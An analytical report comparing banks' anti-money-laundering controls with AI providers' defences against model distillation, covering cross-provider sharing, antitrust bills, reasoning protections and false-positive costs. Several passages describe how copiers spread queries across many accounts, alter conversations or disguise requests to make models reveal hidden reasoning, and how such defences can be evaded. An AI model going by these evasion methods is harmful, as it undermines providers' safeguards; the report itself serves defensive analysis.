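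The total matters most if the four companies sell the same model, for example through its developer's API, two clouds and an aggregator. All 3,600 answers then help him copy that model, much as five deposits of $9,000 add up to $45,000. If the companies sell four different models, he gets only 900 answers a day from each. He can still combine the answers to some extent, because a student model can learn from several teachers. The agencies say Chinese developers try to copy the best features of each American model and spread their activity so that no single company can detect it.

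The agencies also describe automated failover, in which software switches to another route when a provider blocks the one it was using. The first provider would then see a customer disappear, and the second would see one arrive. If they compared the times, they might realise the two events were connected.

A high total could also come from a company running the same benchmark on all four models, or from an honest aggregator, which would use all four every day.

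### Where banks' reports go

Most countries have a financial intelligence unit, an agency that receives reports of suspicious transactions from all the country's banks, analyses them and passes useful ones to investigators. In the United States this is FinCEN. If five banks file SARs on the woman's five helpers, FinCEN can notice that all five sent money to the same cousin. But each bank might see only one ordinary-looking deposit of $9,000 and report nothing, which would leave FinCEN with no reports to compare.

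Few reports lead to an investigation. FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026), a review by the body that sets international standards on money laundering, says Singapore's unit passed on 30,918 reports, or 11 percent of those it received. Of the intelligence reports it produced from these, 17 percent led to a new investigation and 14 percent supported an existing one. If each intelligence report came from one bank report, about 2 percent of all reports received led to a new investigation. The unit also prepared 469 fuller intelligence packages, and 26 percent of those led to a new investigation. More than 80 percent of the country's money-laundering investigations began with complaints from fraud victims.

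Dutch banks filed nearly 250,000 reports in 2020 and more than 530,000 in 2024, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Anti-money laundering checks* (2026), which adds that little is known about how well the system works. The volume is partly deliberate, because Dutch law requires reports of "unusual" transactions, a low threshold that spares banks from investigating each one in depth (Loyens & Loeff, *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan*).

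### Banks that compare notes

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American financial institutions voluntarily share information with one another about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Each institution must register with FinCEN, check that the other has registered, and keep what it learns secure. It may use the information for purposes such as deciding whether to file a SAR or keep a customer, but not for marketing.

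In return, the law protects the bank from liability under federal law, state law or a contract for sharing the information and for not telling the customer about it. Banks still can't reveal that they have filed a SAR, though they can discuss the transactions behind it. If one bank became suspicious of the cousin, it could ask the helpers' banks about their deposits. FinCEN seems to publish little about how often such requests uncover something a bank would have missed.

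Singapore built a shared platform called COSMIC for this purpose. According to the country's central bank and financial regulator, it targets criminals who exploit banks' separate records to control accounts at several of them (MAS, 2024). COSMIC opened on April 1, 2024, with six large banks. A bank can share information about a customer only if the customer shows enough red flags to meet a set threshold (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*, 2026).

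COSMIC initially covered only three risks in commercial banking: misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. It therefore wasn't designed to find five people with $9,000 each. Fintech News Singapore reports that information from COSMIC has led banks to file more reports and close a "significant number" of suspicious accounts, and has helped them and MAS find suspicious networks. Without figures, it is hard to tell how much COSMIC added to what the banks were already finding. MAS plans to add more banks and more types of crime within two years.

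Sharing suspicions could also lead every bank to reject the same innocent customer. According to a commentary in The Edge Singapore, a bank should not drop a customer solely because of information from COSMIC, even if the customer is on the platform's watchlist.

### The Dutch experiment

In July 2020, five Dutch banks set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to look for patterns in their combined payments that none of them could find alone. Together the banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*.

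Each bank was to send encrypted transaction data to TMNL, which would connect the transactions, search for suspicious networks and alert the banks involved, which would then investigate and decide whether to file a report. Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) says the banks would not share information with each other. Mondaq's *Joint Approach To Money Laundering By Dutch Banks Under Fire!* (2024), written by a firm that advises bank customers, says instead that TMNL gave the banks access to one another's transactions above €100. Either way, TMNL didn't wait for a bank to become suspicious, so it might have found the five helpers.

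This was also the main objection to TMNL. The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, was among the critics who called it mass surveillance. Then the European Union agreed on a new money-laundering regulation that limits such sharing to high-risk customers, whereas TMNL collected data on everyone. According to Mondaq, guidance from the Dutch central bank also didn't allow banks to outsource transaction monitoring to a third party. In July 2024 the banks decided to wind down TMNL because its model was incompatible with the new regulation, as O'Donoghue reported in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (2024). There seem to be no published figures on how much laundering TMNL found that the banks had missed.

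The new rules still allow some joint work, and Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) argues that they may even give banks more room to form partnerships. But under Article 75 of the regulation, members generally can't share what they learn with anyone outside the partnership, according to Projective Group's *EU Anti-Money Laundering Package Alert*. And if members can share data only on high-risk customers, they could easily miss a helper with a steady job and an ordinary account.

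### What AI companies share

AI companies' closest counterpart to COSMIC is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. Threats can include suspected attackers and technical signs of their activity, so a copying campaign would seem to qualify. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

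Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun using the Forum to help detect extraction. Anthropic was already sharing indicators with cloud companies and other laboratories, and other companies' observations helped confirm some of its February findings. Nobody has published a case in which sharing revealed a campaign that every company had missed.

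The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had taken a cautious approach to antitrust law even when discussing how to identify extraction, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes this testimony and points out that neither SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, nor any startup belongs to the Forum. An aggregator that isn't a member might hold the record that connects two members' accounts.

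The agencies want AI companies to correlate activity across model providers, clouds and aggregators. The table lists what American banks have for this purpose that AI companies lack.

| Feature | American banks | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Central recipient | FinCEN | None for the whole industry |
| Duty to report | SARs for suspicious activity | None for extraction |
| Legal protection for sharing | Section 314(b) | No specific antitrust protection |
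| Common format | FinCEN's standard forms | No public standard for extraction |

A common format matters because companies can't easily combine records that measure different things. One provider may count queries and another tokens, or one may report accounts and another individual users. If they also define extraction differently, one may report a whole relay while the other reports only the accounts whose exchanges went into training.

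The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing, Incident Reporting, Incident Response* (2026) argues against treating these three activities as one, because a mechanism designed for all of them may serve none of them well. Banks separate the first two, sharing information with each other under section 314(b) and sending SARs to FinCEN. A provider trying to stop a campaign within hours needs indicators from other companies, while an official considering sanctions needs a careful account of who was behind it.

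### Antitrust law and the bills of 2026

Antitrust law forbids competitors to collude, for instance by fixing prices or jointly refusing to deal with a customer. It doesn't generally forbid them to warn each other about fraud, and a Just Security article acknowledges that some sharing about AI threats is probably lawful already. But company lawyers may advise against sharing if the limits are unclear. The Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and by August 2026 they had issued no guidance on sharing information about AI security.

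Cybersecurity provides a precedent. In 2014 the two agencies said antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, and in 2015 Congress passed a law to protect such sharing. Senator Schiff's office says in a summary of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) that AI companies have no equivalent protection.

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced that bill on July 23 (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). It would let companies exchange information and assistance to deal with certain AI security risks (U.S. Senate, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). One such risk is that China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an organisation one of them controls, will distil a model in a way that seriously threatens national security.

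The bill offers less protection than section 314(b). It covers antitrust claims but not claims that a company broke privacy law or a contract. A company would also have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons, which could be difficult for a provider that also wants to stop a competitor from taking its customers. The bill would not protect a boycott, which might include an agreement by all providers to ban anyone on a shared list. Providers would be safer if each one investigated the customer and made its own decision. The bill creates no duty to report, no central recipient for reports and no common format.

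A more contentious part of the bill would let companies agree to delay releasing or developing AI if they notified the Justice Department first. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration criticised a similar request from AI companies for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Permission to share a list of suspicious accounts is a much smaller request, but the dispute could delay it if Congress considers both together. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had earlier secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. Companies still had no such exemption in September.

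The AI Cyber Defense Act could help with the common format by giving companies a shared definition of a distillation attack. Johnson reports that the bill covers attackers from the same four countries, including organisations elsewhere that work for companies based in those countries. Providers often can't tell at first which country a copier is in, so they would need to record the same information about every suspected campaign.

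The Just Security article attributes much of the lack of cooperation to antitrust fears, but it was written by people with an interest in the bill, whose institute advised the bill's sponsors and supports it. The article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also matter. An antitrust safe harbour wouldn't make a company tell its rivals which of its defences had failed.

### Who else should see the records?

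Pooling data about customers creates a privacy risk. People ask AI models about their health, their marriages and their employers' secrets, and a shared collection of their prompts would be a tempting target for hackers and governments. Companies can reduce the risk by sharing e-mail domains, network addresses and hashes instead of prompts. Somebody could still hash every possible phone number and look for matches, but hashing with a secret key makes this much harder.

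They could also share information only about accounts they already suspect, as banks do on COSMIC. This protects most customers but misses the competitor in the earlier example, because no provider found his 900 queries a day suspicious. To catch him, they would have to compare records of ordinary customers too, as TMNL did.

As a compromise, providers could keep prompts to themselves and send an independent organisation only a hashed identity and a daily count for each customer. The organisation would tell the providers when a combined total passed the joint limit, and they could then look at their own records more closely. But it would still hold a record of which AI services millions of people use, and somebody would have to make sure it didn't use that record for anything else.

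Competitors might also misuse what they learned. A provider that knew how much a business spent with rival providers could offer that business a discount, or keep its own prices high if it saw that few customers were leaving. The independent organisation could prevent some of this by reporting only that a customer had passed the limit, without giving the total or naming the other providers. The Senate bill excludes exchanges of price information and requires companies to have controls against using shared data for other purposes.

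Small companies worry instead that the largest providers, if they run the system, may learn a lot about a startup's customers while giving it little in return, or may wrongly label a competing aggregator as a front for copiers. Opening membership to smaller firms would help, but a copier could then set up a small firm to learn what the other members had noticed about him. Banks have less of this problem because they need a licence to operate, whereas anybody can start an AI aggregator.

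## Does limiting what each answer reveals work better than finding the accounts?

Limiting what each answer reveals probably protects a model's hidden reasoning better than finding the accounts does, because it works no matter how many accounts the copier has. It protects ordinary answers much less, because a provider can't hide those from the people who pay for them.

### Making an answer worth less

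A bank can report or freeze a launderer's money once it becomes suspicious, but until then a $9,000 deposit is worth $9,000 to the launderer. The bank can't make launderers' cash worth less without doing the same to honest customers' cash, so its controls depend on finding the right accounts. A model provider also controls what each answer contains. If it can leave out something that copiers need and most customers don't, copying becomes less useful even if the provider never identifies the copiers.

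As with identity checks, extraction stops being worthwhile when an account costs more than *n*(*v* − *p*), where *n* is the number of exchanges the account yields, *v* is the value of an answer and *p* is the price of its tokens. If an account yields 1,150 exchanges, each answer is worth 50 cents and its tokens cost two cents, the copier can pay up to $552 for the account. If the provider reduces the value of an answer to 10 cents, the copier can pay only $92. If an answer is worth two cents or less, copying isn't profitable even when accounts are free.

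### Full reasoning and summaries

The model's reasoning is the obvious thing to leave out of an answer, since most customers mainly want the result. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum counts reasoning extraction among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation.

Anthropic compared a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 with one trained on summaries of that reasoning. The first scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, and the second scored 71.8 percent, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article about the company's October announcement.

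Summaries may still be worth having. If the student had scored 60 percent before training, summaries would have given it 58 percent of the improvement that full reasoning did, but only 17 percent if it had started at 70 percent.

O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact reasoning when it trained student models on coding and defensive security work. But O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning, because customers pay for it and may need it to notice that an AI agent is going wrong.

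### Anthropic's October measures

Anthropic's API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with each new message so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. The customer can't read the reasoning, but Claude can. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that copiers were altering earlier parts of conversations to make Claude print its reasoning. According to OpenAI, the people behind the July campaign against the company also manipulated its model into reproducing its reasoning, without breaking any encryption.

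The API now checks that the reasoning comes back with the same conversation that produced it. If the conversation has changed, the API either returns an error or, if the developer chooses, removes the reasoning and continues. Anthropic first applied this check to accounts opened on or after August 31, because it saw the most abuse among new accounts. The check now covers every account on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Older accounts are still exempt on four other models, which could make those accounts more valuable to account merchants.

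Several Claude models can read the reasoning only if it is sent from the account that created it or from a linked account, such as another in the same organisation. Anthropic says this makes it harder for a copier to move saved conversations to a new account after a ban. Older Claude models also can't read newer models' reasoning, so a copier can't take it to a model with weaker safeguards.

As 许 describes, Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to block requests for the reasoning, including some disguised as translation tasks. Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits and have to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began. At the average rate per account during Alibaba's peak, an account would send about 70 queries in two hours.

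### What fell by 90 percent?

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that the measures have reduced the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying, more precisely, that copiers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

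The estimate therefore covers only reasoning, which is not all a copier might want. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and Anthropic said in February that laboratories also use Claude to generate tasks for training their own models. Neither use requires Claude's hidden reasoning, so both could continue even as copiers extracted fewer reasoning tokens.

Cutting a student's data by 90 percent can reduce what it learns by less than 90 percent. In Khilar's maths experiments, a student gained almost half as much from 1,000 queries as from 10,000.

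Anthropic can presumably count only the extraction it notices. If copiers found a method that its classifiers missed, the measured total could fall while the real one rose. The check on altered conversations had been in place for only six weeks when Anthropic published the estimate, so copiers had had little time to adapt. Some may have moved to other companies' models, which Anthropic warns they can do. Anthropic was also restricting the reasoning and banning accounts at the same time, so nobody can tell from the estimate which had more effect.

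### From 54 percent to 0.2 percent

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, describes a similar mix of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O’Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) describes these rates as averages across the tests.

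They make it possible to compare the two approaches, at least roughly. Suppose an account costs *c* dollars and lasts for *n* attempts, each attempt costs *p* in tokens and a proportion *s* of attempts succeed. Each successful extraction then costs

$$\frac{c/n + p}{s}$$

The table assumes $2 accounts and two cents' worth of tokens per attempt, including failed ones.

| When the provider bans an account | Cost if 54% of attempts succeed | Cost if 0.2% succeed |
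|---|---|---|
| After 2,000 attempts | $0.04 | $10.50 |
| After 50 attempts | $0.11 | $30.00 |

Banning accounts 40 times sooner makes each extraction about three times as expensive, while the lower success rate makes it 270 times as expensive. Bans matter more when accounts are harder to get. If each account cost $50, the faster bans would make each extraction about 23 times as expensive.

The two approaches also help each other. At a success rate of 0.2 percent, a copier fails 499 times for every success, and each failure is a suspicious request that the provider can use to find his accounts.

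But an average rate of 0.2 percent could mean that every method works occasionally, or that one method in 500 works every time. In the second case, the defence would hardly hinder a copier who found that method until OpenAI fixed the weakness.

### Can a copier manage without the exact reasoning?

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers usually test defences too early, immediately after the student has trained on the teacher's outputs. A real laboratory would probably then use reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems and a program rewards good answers. This further training can make up for some of what the copied data lacked.

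Some defences that seemed to work before reinforcement learning failed after it. Javaheri and colleagues used data that was easy to get from existing APIs, and improved their student models' reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden reasoning would. They conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it reveals enough for a copier to roughly reconstruct the reasoning.

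This seriously challenges the case for summaries. It also seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding, since OpenAI's student models were also trained with reinforcement learning and still did better with exact reasoning. However, OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, and more might have closed the gap. The difference between 80.4 and 71.8 percent in Anthropic's experiment might also shrink with more training.

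A fair test would therefore continue until the student stopped improving, and would include a second student given the same reinforcement learning but no data from the provider. Without that comparison, a tester could credit the copied data with gains that came from reinforcement learning. The test should also count the cost of the extra training, because a defence that forces a copier to spend far more on computing could be useful even if the student eventually catches up.

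Javaheri and colleagues suggest that protecting whole batches of answers could work better than protecting each answer separately. But if a copier spreads the batch over many accounts, the provider may again have to work out which answers belong together.

### Stopping the pieces from adding up

*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that takes account of everything a customer has received and also makes it harder to combine answers from several accounts. It protects encoders, which are models that turn an input into a list of numbers. Customers use these lists to build software, such as a program that reads house numbers in photographs. A customer building that program sends similar pictures and gets similar lists back, while someone trying to copy the encoder sends pictures of all kinds to capture its whole range.

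B4B sorts the lists into buckets, so that similar lists usually fall into the same one. It records the fraction of buckets, *E*, that each account has filled, and adds random noise to the account's answers. The size of the noise is

$$\sigma = \lambda\left(e^{\frac{E}{\beta}\ln\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}} - 1\right)$$

The provider chooses β, the fraction of buckets filled at which the noise should reach about α, and a small number λ that keeps the noise low until then. If α is 5, β is 0.9 and λ is 0.001, the noise is about 0.016 for an account that has filled 30 percent of the buckets, about 0.29 at 60 percent and about 5 at 90 percent.

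Used alone, this would encourage something very like structuring. A copier could use three accounts, each covering a different 30 percent of the buckets, and get noise of 0.016 instead of 5 on everything.

B4B therefore also transforms each account's lists differently, for example by reordering the numbers. This doesn't hurt a customer with one account, because all of its lists are still consistent with one another. But the copier's three sets of lists don't match, so he first has to work out how to convert them into a common form, which takes extra queries and computing. In tests with image encoders, the copies were still worse after the conversion. An honest company with several accounts could have the same difficulty, unless the provider knew the accounts belonged together and gave them all the same transformation.

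A provider can't shuffle the words of a written answer, because the customer has to read it. It has more freedom with encrypted reasoning, which customers only store and send back. Anthropic's rule makes one account's reasoning useless to an unlinked account, which has much the same effect as B4B's transformations. But the competitor with 500 accounts can still combine the final answers from all of them.

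### Giving suspected copiers worse answers

A provider could also give worse answers to accounts it suspects of copying. B4B's noise does this automatically. With a language model, the provider might switch the account to a weaker model or introduce mistakes. In February Anthropic said it was developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers, but it didn't describe them.

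Adding deliberate mistakes is a poor way to limit what answers reveal. A copier already throws away code that fails his tests, so obvious mistakes would waste some of his queries but wouldn't spoil his student model. To do more damage, the mistakes would have to be subtle enough to pass his tests, and then they would probably pass an honest programmer's tests too.

Secretly altering answers would harm a wrongly suspected customer more than blocking them would. A blocked customer knows about the block and can complain, which gives the provider a chance to correct its error. Someone who receives altered code without a warning may put it into a payroll system and never learn why it fails. Banks also keep their suspicions secret when they file a SAR, but they still credit the customer's deposit in full.

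The same objection applies to relays even when the provider's suspicion is correct. The relay's operator may be collecting training data, but the people asking the questions are often students and programmers who want to use the answers.

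## What do these controls cost honest users, and how well do they work?

Even an accurate detector can flag more honest accounts than abusive ones, because honest accounts are far more common. Banks have had this problem for decades. Their controls give investigators useful information, but most alerts and reports lead to no further action, and nobody has shown that the system as a whole reduces crime.

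### Ten thousand honest accounts

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of honest accounts that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged accounts that are really abusive. If a proportion *b* of all accounts are sybils, and the detector catches a proportion *r* of them with a false-positive rate of *f*, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 5,000 are sybils. A detector that catches 90 percent of the sybils with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent flags 4,500 sybils and about 10,000 honest accounts, a precision of about 31 percent. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban more than two honest customers for each sybil.

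| Sybils caught | False-positive rate | Sybils flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 4,500 | about 100,000 | 4% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 4,500 | about 10,000 | 31% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 5,000 | about 10,000 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 4,500 | about 1,000 | 82% |

Catching every sybil would barely improve precision, but cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would raise it to 82 percent. Narrowing the search helps even more. If 100,000 accounts have both a disposable e-mail address and a virtual payment card, and 4,000 of them are sybils, the original detector would flag 3,600 sybils and only 96 honest accounts. But a search limited to that group would miss the 1,000 sybils outside it.

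These figures are for a single run. A detector that ran every week and made independent errors would flag about 5 percent of honest accounts over a year, or half a million people.

### A false-positive rate of what?

Published rates often count something other than accounts. Liu and colleagues' 0.3 percent counted batches of queries, and Khilar's 1.9 percent counted samples of a week's traffic. Neither gives the share of honest customers a provider would flag. A provider might instead publish a rate for requests, which can look reassuringly low. If a classifier wrongly flags a proportion *f* of honest requests, the chance that it flags a customer at least once in *n* requests is

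$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

With *f* at 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one false flag is 2 percent for an honest customer who sends 20 requests, 18 percent for one who sends 200 and 63 percent for one who sends 1,000. Waiting for three flags before acting would cut the risk to about 0.1 percent at 200 requests, but only to 8 percent at 1,000.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they probably aren't. A researcher who studies how models reason may send the same kind of request all day, and a classifier that misclassifies one will probably misclassify the rest. Fewer customers would be affected than the calculation implies, but they would be affected constantly.

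### Sixteen million alerts

The best figures on banks' alerts come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 members of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks. These banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Several alerts can lead to one SAR, so the share of alerts that led to none was probably somewhat below 96 percent.

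At banks that tracked follow-ups, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of suspicious activity reports and an average of 0.44 percent of currency transaction reports. If the 4 percent rate held at all 19 banks, law enforcement followed up about once for every 625 alerts. At banks that sorted alerts by type, 18 percent of alerts concerned structuring.

Follow-ups understate how much investigators use the reports, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 63.9 million searches in a year when institutions filed 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million CTRs. About 65,000 of the SARs, or 1.4 percent, mentioned information sharing under section 314(b), though banks might have filed many of those without it.

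However, a search doesn't mean that anyone read a report. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that 167 million CTRs were filed in the ten years to September 2023. Law enforcement opened about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's portal in that period. Some agencies also use copies on their own systems, but even counting those, agencies opened less than 3 percent of the ten years' reports during 2023.

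Agencies may also open reports that turn out not to be useful. They opened about half of the CTRs that named more than 50 people, compared with 2.3 percent of all CTRs, but some officials told GAO that reports with many names are hard to interpret and tend to produce false matches.

### Useful to investigators

The tax agency's criminal investigators give a much more favourable account. According to IRS (2026), they checked 94 percent of their cases against the reports in fiscal 2025, and almost 89 percent of their investigations had a report on the main suspect. This is compatible with the banks' 4 percent, which is the share of reports that interest an investigator. There are millions of reports and far fewer suspects, so most suspects can have a report even if few reports interest an investigator.

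A report on a suspect may still have added little to the case. Only 11.7 percent of the investigations began with a report. FinCEN traces 89 percent of those to a SAR and 9 percent to a CTR, so CTRs started about one investigation in a hundred. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91 percent of agencies called CTRs important to their work, but 90 percent could have used SARs instead, and 64 percent could have done so about as efficiently.

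GAO concluded that the Treasury could reduce the number of unused reports, for example by raising the threshold. Adjusting it for inflation would have eliminated at least 90 percent of CTRs each year since 2014. The IRS points out that in nearly half of the investigations it opened in 2025, the main suspect had a CTR below $20,000. It doesn't say how many of those suspects also had a larger CTR or a SAR.

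Counting opened CTRs also misses what people do to avoid them. Many officials told GAO that the reporting rule pushes criminals into behaviour that is easier to notice, such as structuring. From 2019 through 2023, institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year in SARs, and agencies opened structuring SARs over 450,000 times a year through 2022. The threshold may therefore help investigators even when a criminal avoids a CTR.

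### Does it reduce crime?

The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's study employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on compliance. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* describes a later survey by the institute, in which completing a SAR took an average of 21.41 hours, ten times FinCEN's estimate.

Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) makes the best-known case against the system, arguing that it affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes Pol's estimate that authorities worldwide intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Pol doubts that stricter enforcement against banks would fix this, and suspects that the policy itself is badly designed. Officials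 have never set measurable targets for reducing crime, so they judge the system by its activity.

Pol admits that the data are poor and the findings can't be definitive. According to *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (AML stands for anti-money laundering), there are no credible estimates of how much money criminals launder. But even if criminals made only $1 trillion, the authorities would be intercepting just 0.3 percent of it. The bigger weakness of Pol's findings is that intercepted money is only one possible benefit of the controls.

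Controls can also work by making crime more expensive. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) cites research on six Dutch operations that smuggled drug money to Colombia, typically in packages of €300,000. Large-note conversion, couriers and other expenses cost 10 to 15 percent of the money, or €30,000 to €45,000 per package. A bank transfer might have cost 0.5 percent. On this view, the difference works like a tax on drug dealing, even if the police never find a package.

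Six operations that the police caught may not be typical, and the smugglers could have had other reasons to avoid banks. One reader of the post also objected that the fees go to other criminals. Still, the example shows a gap in Pol's calculation.

Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed the wider evidence and found no sign that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. This finding is compatible with the Dutch example, since a cost of 15 percent could have stayed the same for years. They did find evidence that the system helps police act against criminal enterprises. Reuter nevertheless called the results "somewhere between disappointing and wretched", according to Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*.

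More suspicious transaction reports don't seem to lead to more convictions. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, compared the number of reports in 28 EU countries from 2006 to 2014 with convictions over the following years. Countries with more reports had more convictions, but each extra report added less than the one before. They then compared each country with itself over time, which removes lasting national differences such as reporting laws. Once they also allowed for the general rise in both reports and convictions, the relationship disappeared. Reports might still deter crime or help recover money without leading to a conviction, and the data on convictions were patchy.

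### Seizing a shop's takings

Structuring enforcement has harmed many people who had no connection to organised crime. Between fiscal 2012 and 2015, the IRS seized $130.6 million in cases based mainly on structuring. It used civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property without convicting its owner. For its 2017 report, *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reviewed a sample of structuring cases.

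Techdirt's *Investigation Finds IRS Seized Millions Of Dollars From Innocent Individuals* reports that the reviewers found an illegal source or other illegal activity in only 26 of the 278 cases where they could determine where the money came from. Of the other 252, 210 involved businesses that handle cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. The IRS said it aimed to disrupt criminal enterprises, and by that standard its precision was about 9 percent. Some of the owners may still have been guilty of structuring, since the offence also covers honestly earned money.

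According to TIGTA, investigators made little effort to find out the purpose of the deposits before acting, relying mainly on their pattern and usually interviewing owners only after taking the money. Owners gave realistic explanations in 54 cases, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanations. In 37 cases the government seemed to have offered not to prosecute as part of a deal over the money. It kept $17.1 million in 231 cases involving legally earned money, an average of about $74,000 per case.

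The IRS had already changed its policy in October 2014, and the number of investigations with such seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 the next year. But an agency can reverse its own policy, so members of Congress wanted a law. Money Laundering News (2017) reported that they reintroduced a bill, the RESPECT Act, days after the inspector general's review. Its main restriction became law in July 2019 as part of the Taxpayer First Act. The IRS can now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime. The owner can also ask for a prompt court hearing. The Act did not change the offence of structuring.

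### Accounts closed without a reason

Banks can also shut out honest customers without government involvement. Because SARs are secret, a careful bank may refuse to discuss its suspicions at all. If it closes an account because it mistook, say, the sale of a boat for laundering, the customer may never learn why and so may be unable to correct the mistake.

Banks sometimes drop a whole group of customers, a practice they call de-risking. Suppose a bank earns $20,000 a year from a small money-transfer company. Monitoring the company costs $12,000, and the bank estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 million fine, an expected cost of $10,000. The bank loses $2,000 a year on average, so it closes the account even though it is 99.9 percent confident that it won't be fined. Every bank that makes the same calculation will also reject similar companies.

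In February 2015, Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of companies that carried much of the money Somali Americans sent to their relatives. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) says banks commonly cut ties with entire poor countries, and that South Sudan has had trouble obtaining international finance because it can't meet the global standards.

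Most high-risk customers give banks no reason to report them. Banks in the Bank Policy Institute's study considered about 2.36 million customers high-risk. A median of roughly 6 percent were the subject of a SAR, and law enforcement inquired about 0.3 percent. There is little research on how these controls harm society. Judge and Kashyap (2024) say in *Anti Money Laundering* that the system can restrict access to banking and infringe civil liberties, often in ways that people don't notice, but has received extremely little public or academic debate.

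### Honest users who look like copiers

Researchers who test models are probably the customers most likely to resemble copiers. They send thousands of standard questions, often from several accounts, like the honest benchmark users who set off Khilar's monitor. Some safety researchers also need to ask a model about its reasoning, which a classifier against reasoning extraction is designed to detect.

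Anthropic's charges for blocked requests would probably be minor. If a researcher sends 10,000 prompts at two cents each and the classifier wrongly blocks 3 percent of them, the charge is $6. The 300 missing answers matter more. If the model would have answered them all correctly, counting them as failures would lower its score from, say, 80 to 77 percent. Software that resends failed requests could make things worse, since the provider might mistake the repeats for deliberate persistence.

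Anthropic's check on altered conversations can break ordinary software. Programs often shorten old messages so that a long conversation still fits within the model's limit, and some remove customers' names for privacy. If such a program alters a conversation that the check covers, it may get an error instead of an answer. A developer who follows Anthropic's announcements can fix this fairly easily, but a dentist whose booking assistant was built by a contractor who has since left might find that it has stopped working.

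Banning every account that shares a network address with a copier can punish honest users, because mobile phone companies, campuses and offices put many people behind one address. If five of 400 accounts on an address belong to a copier, banning all 400 has a precision of about 1 percent.

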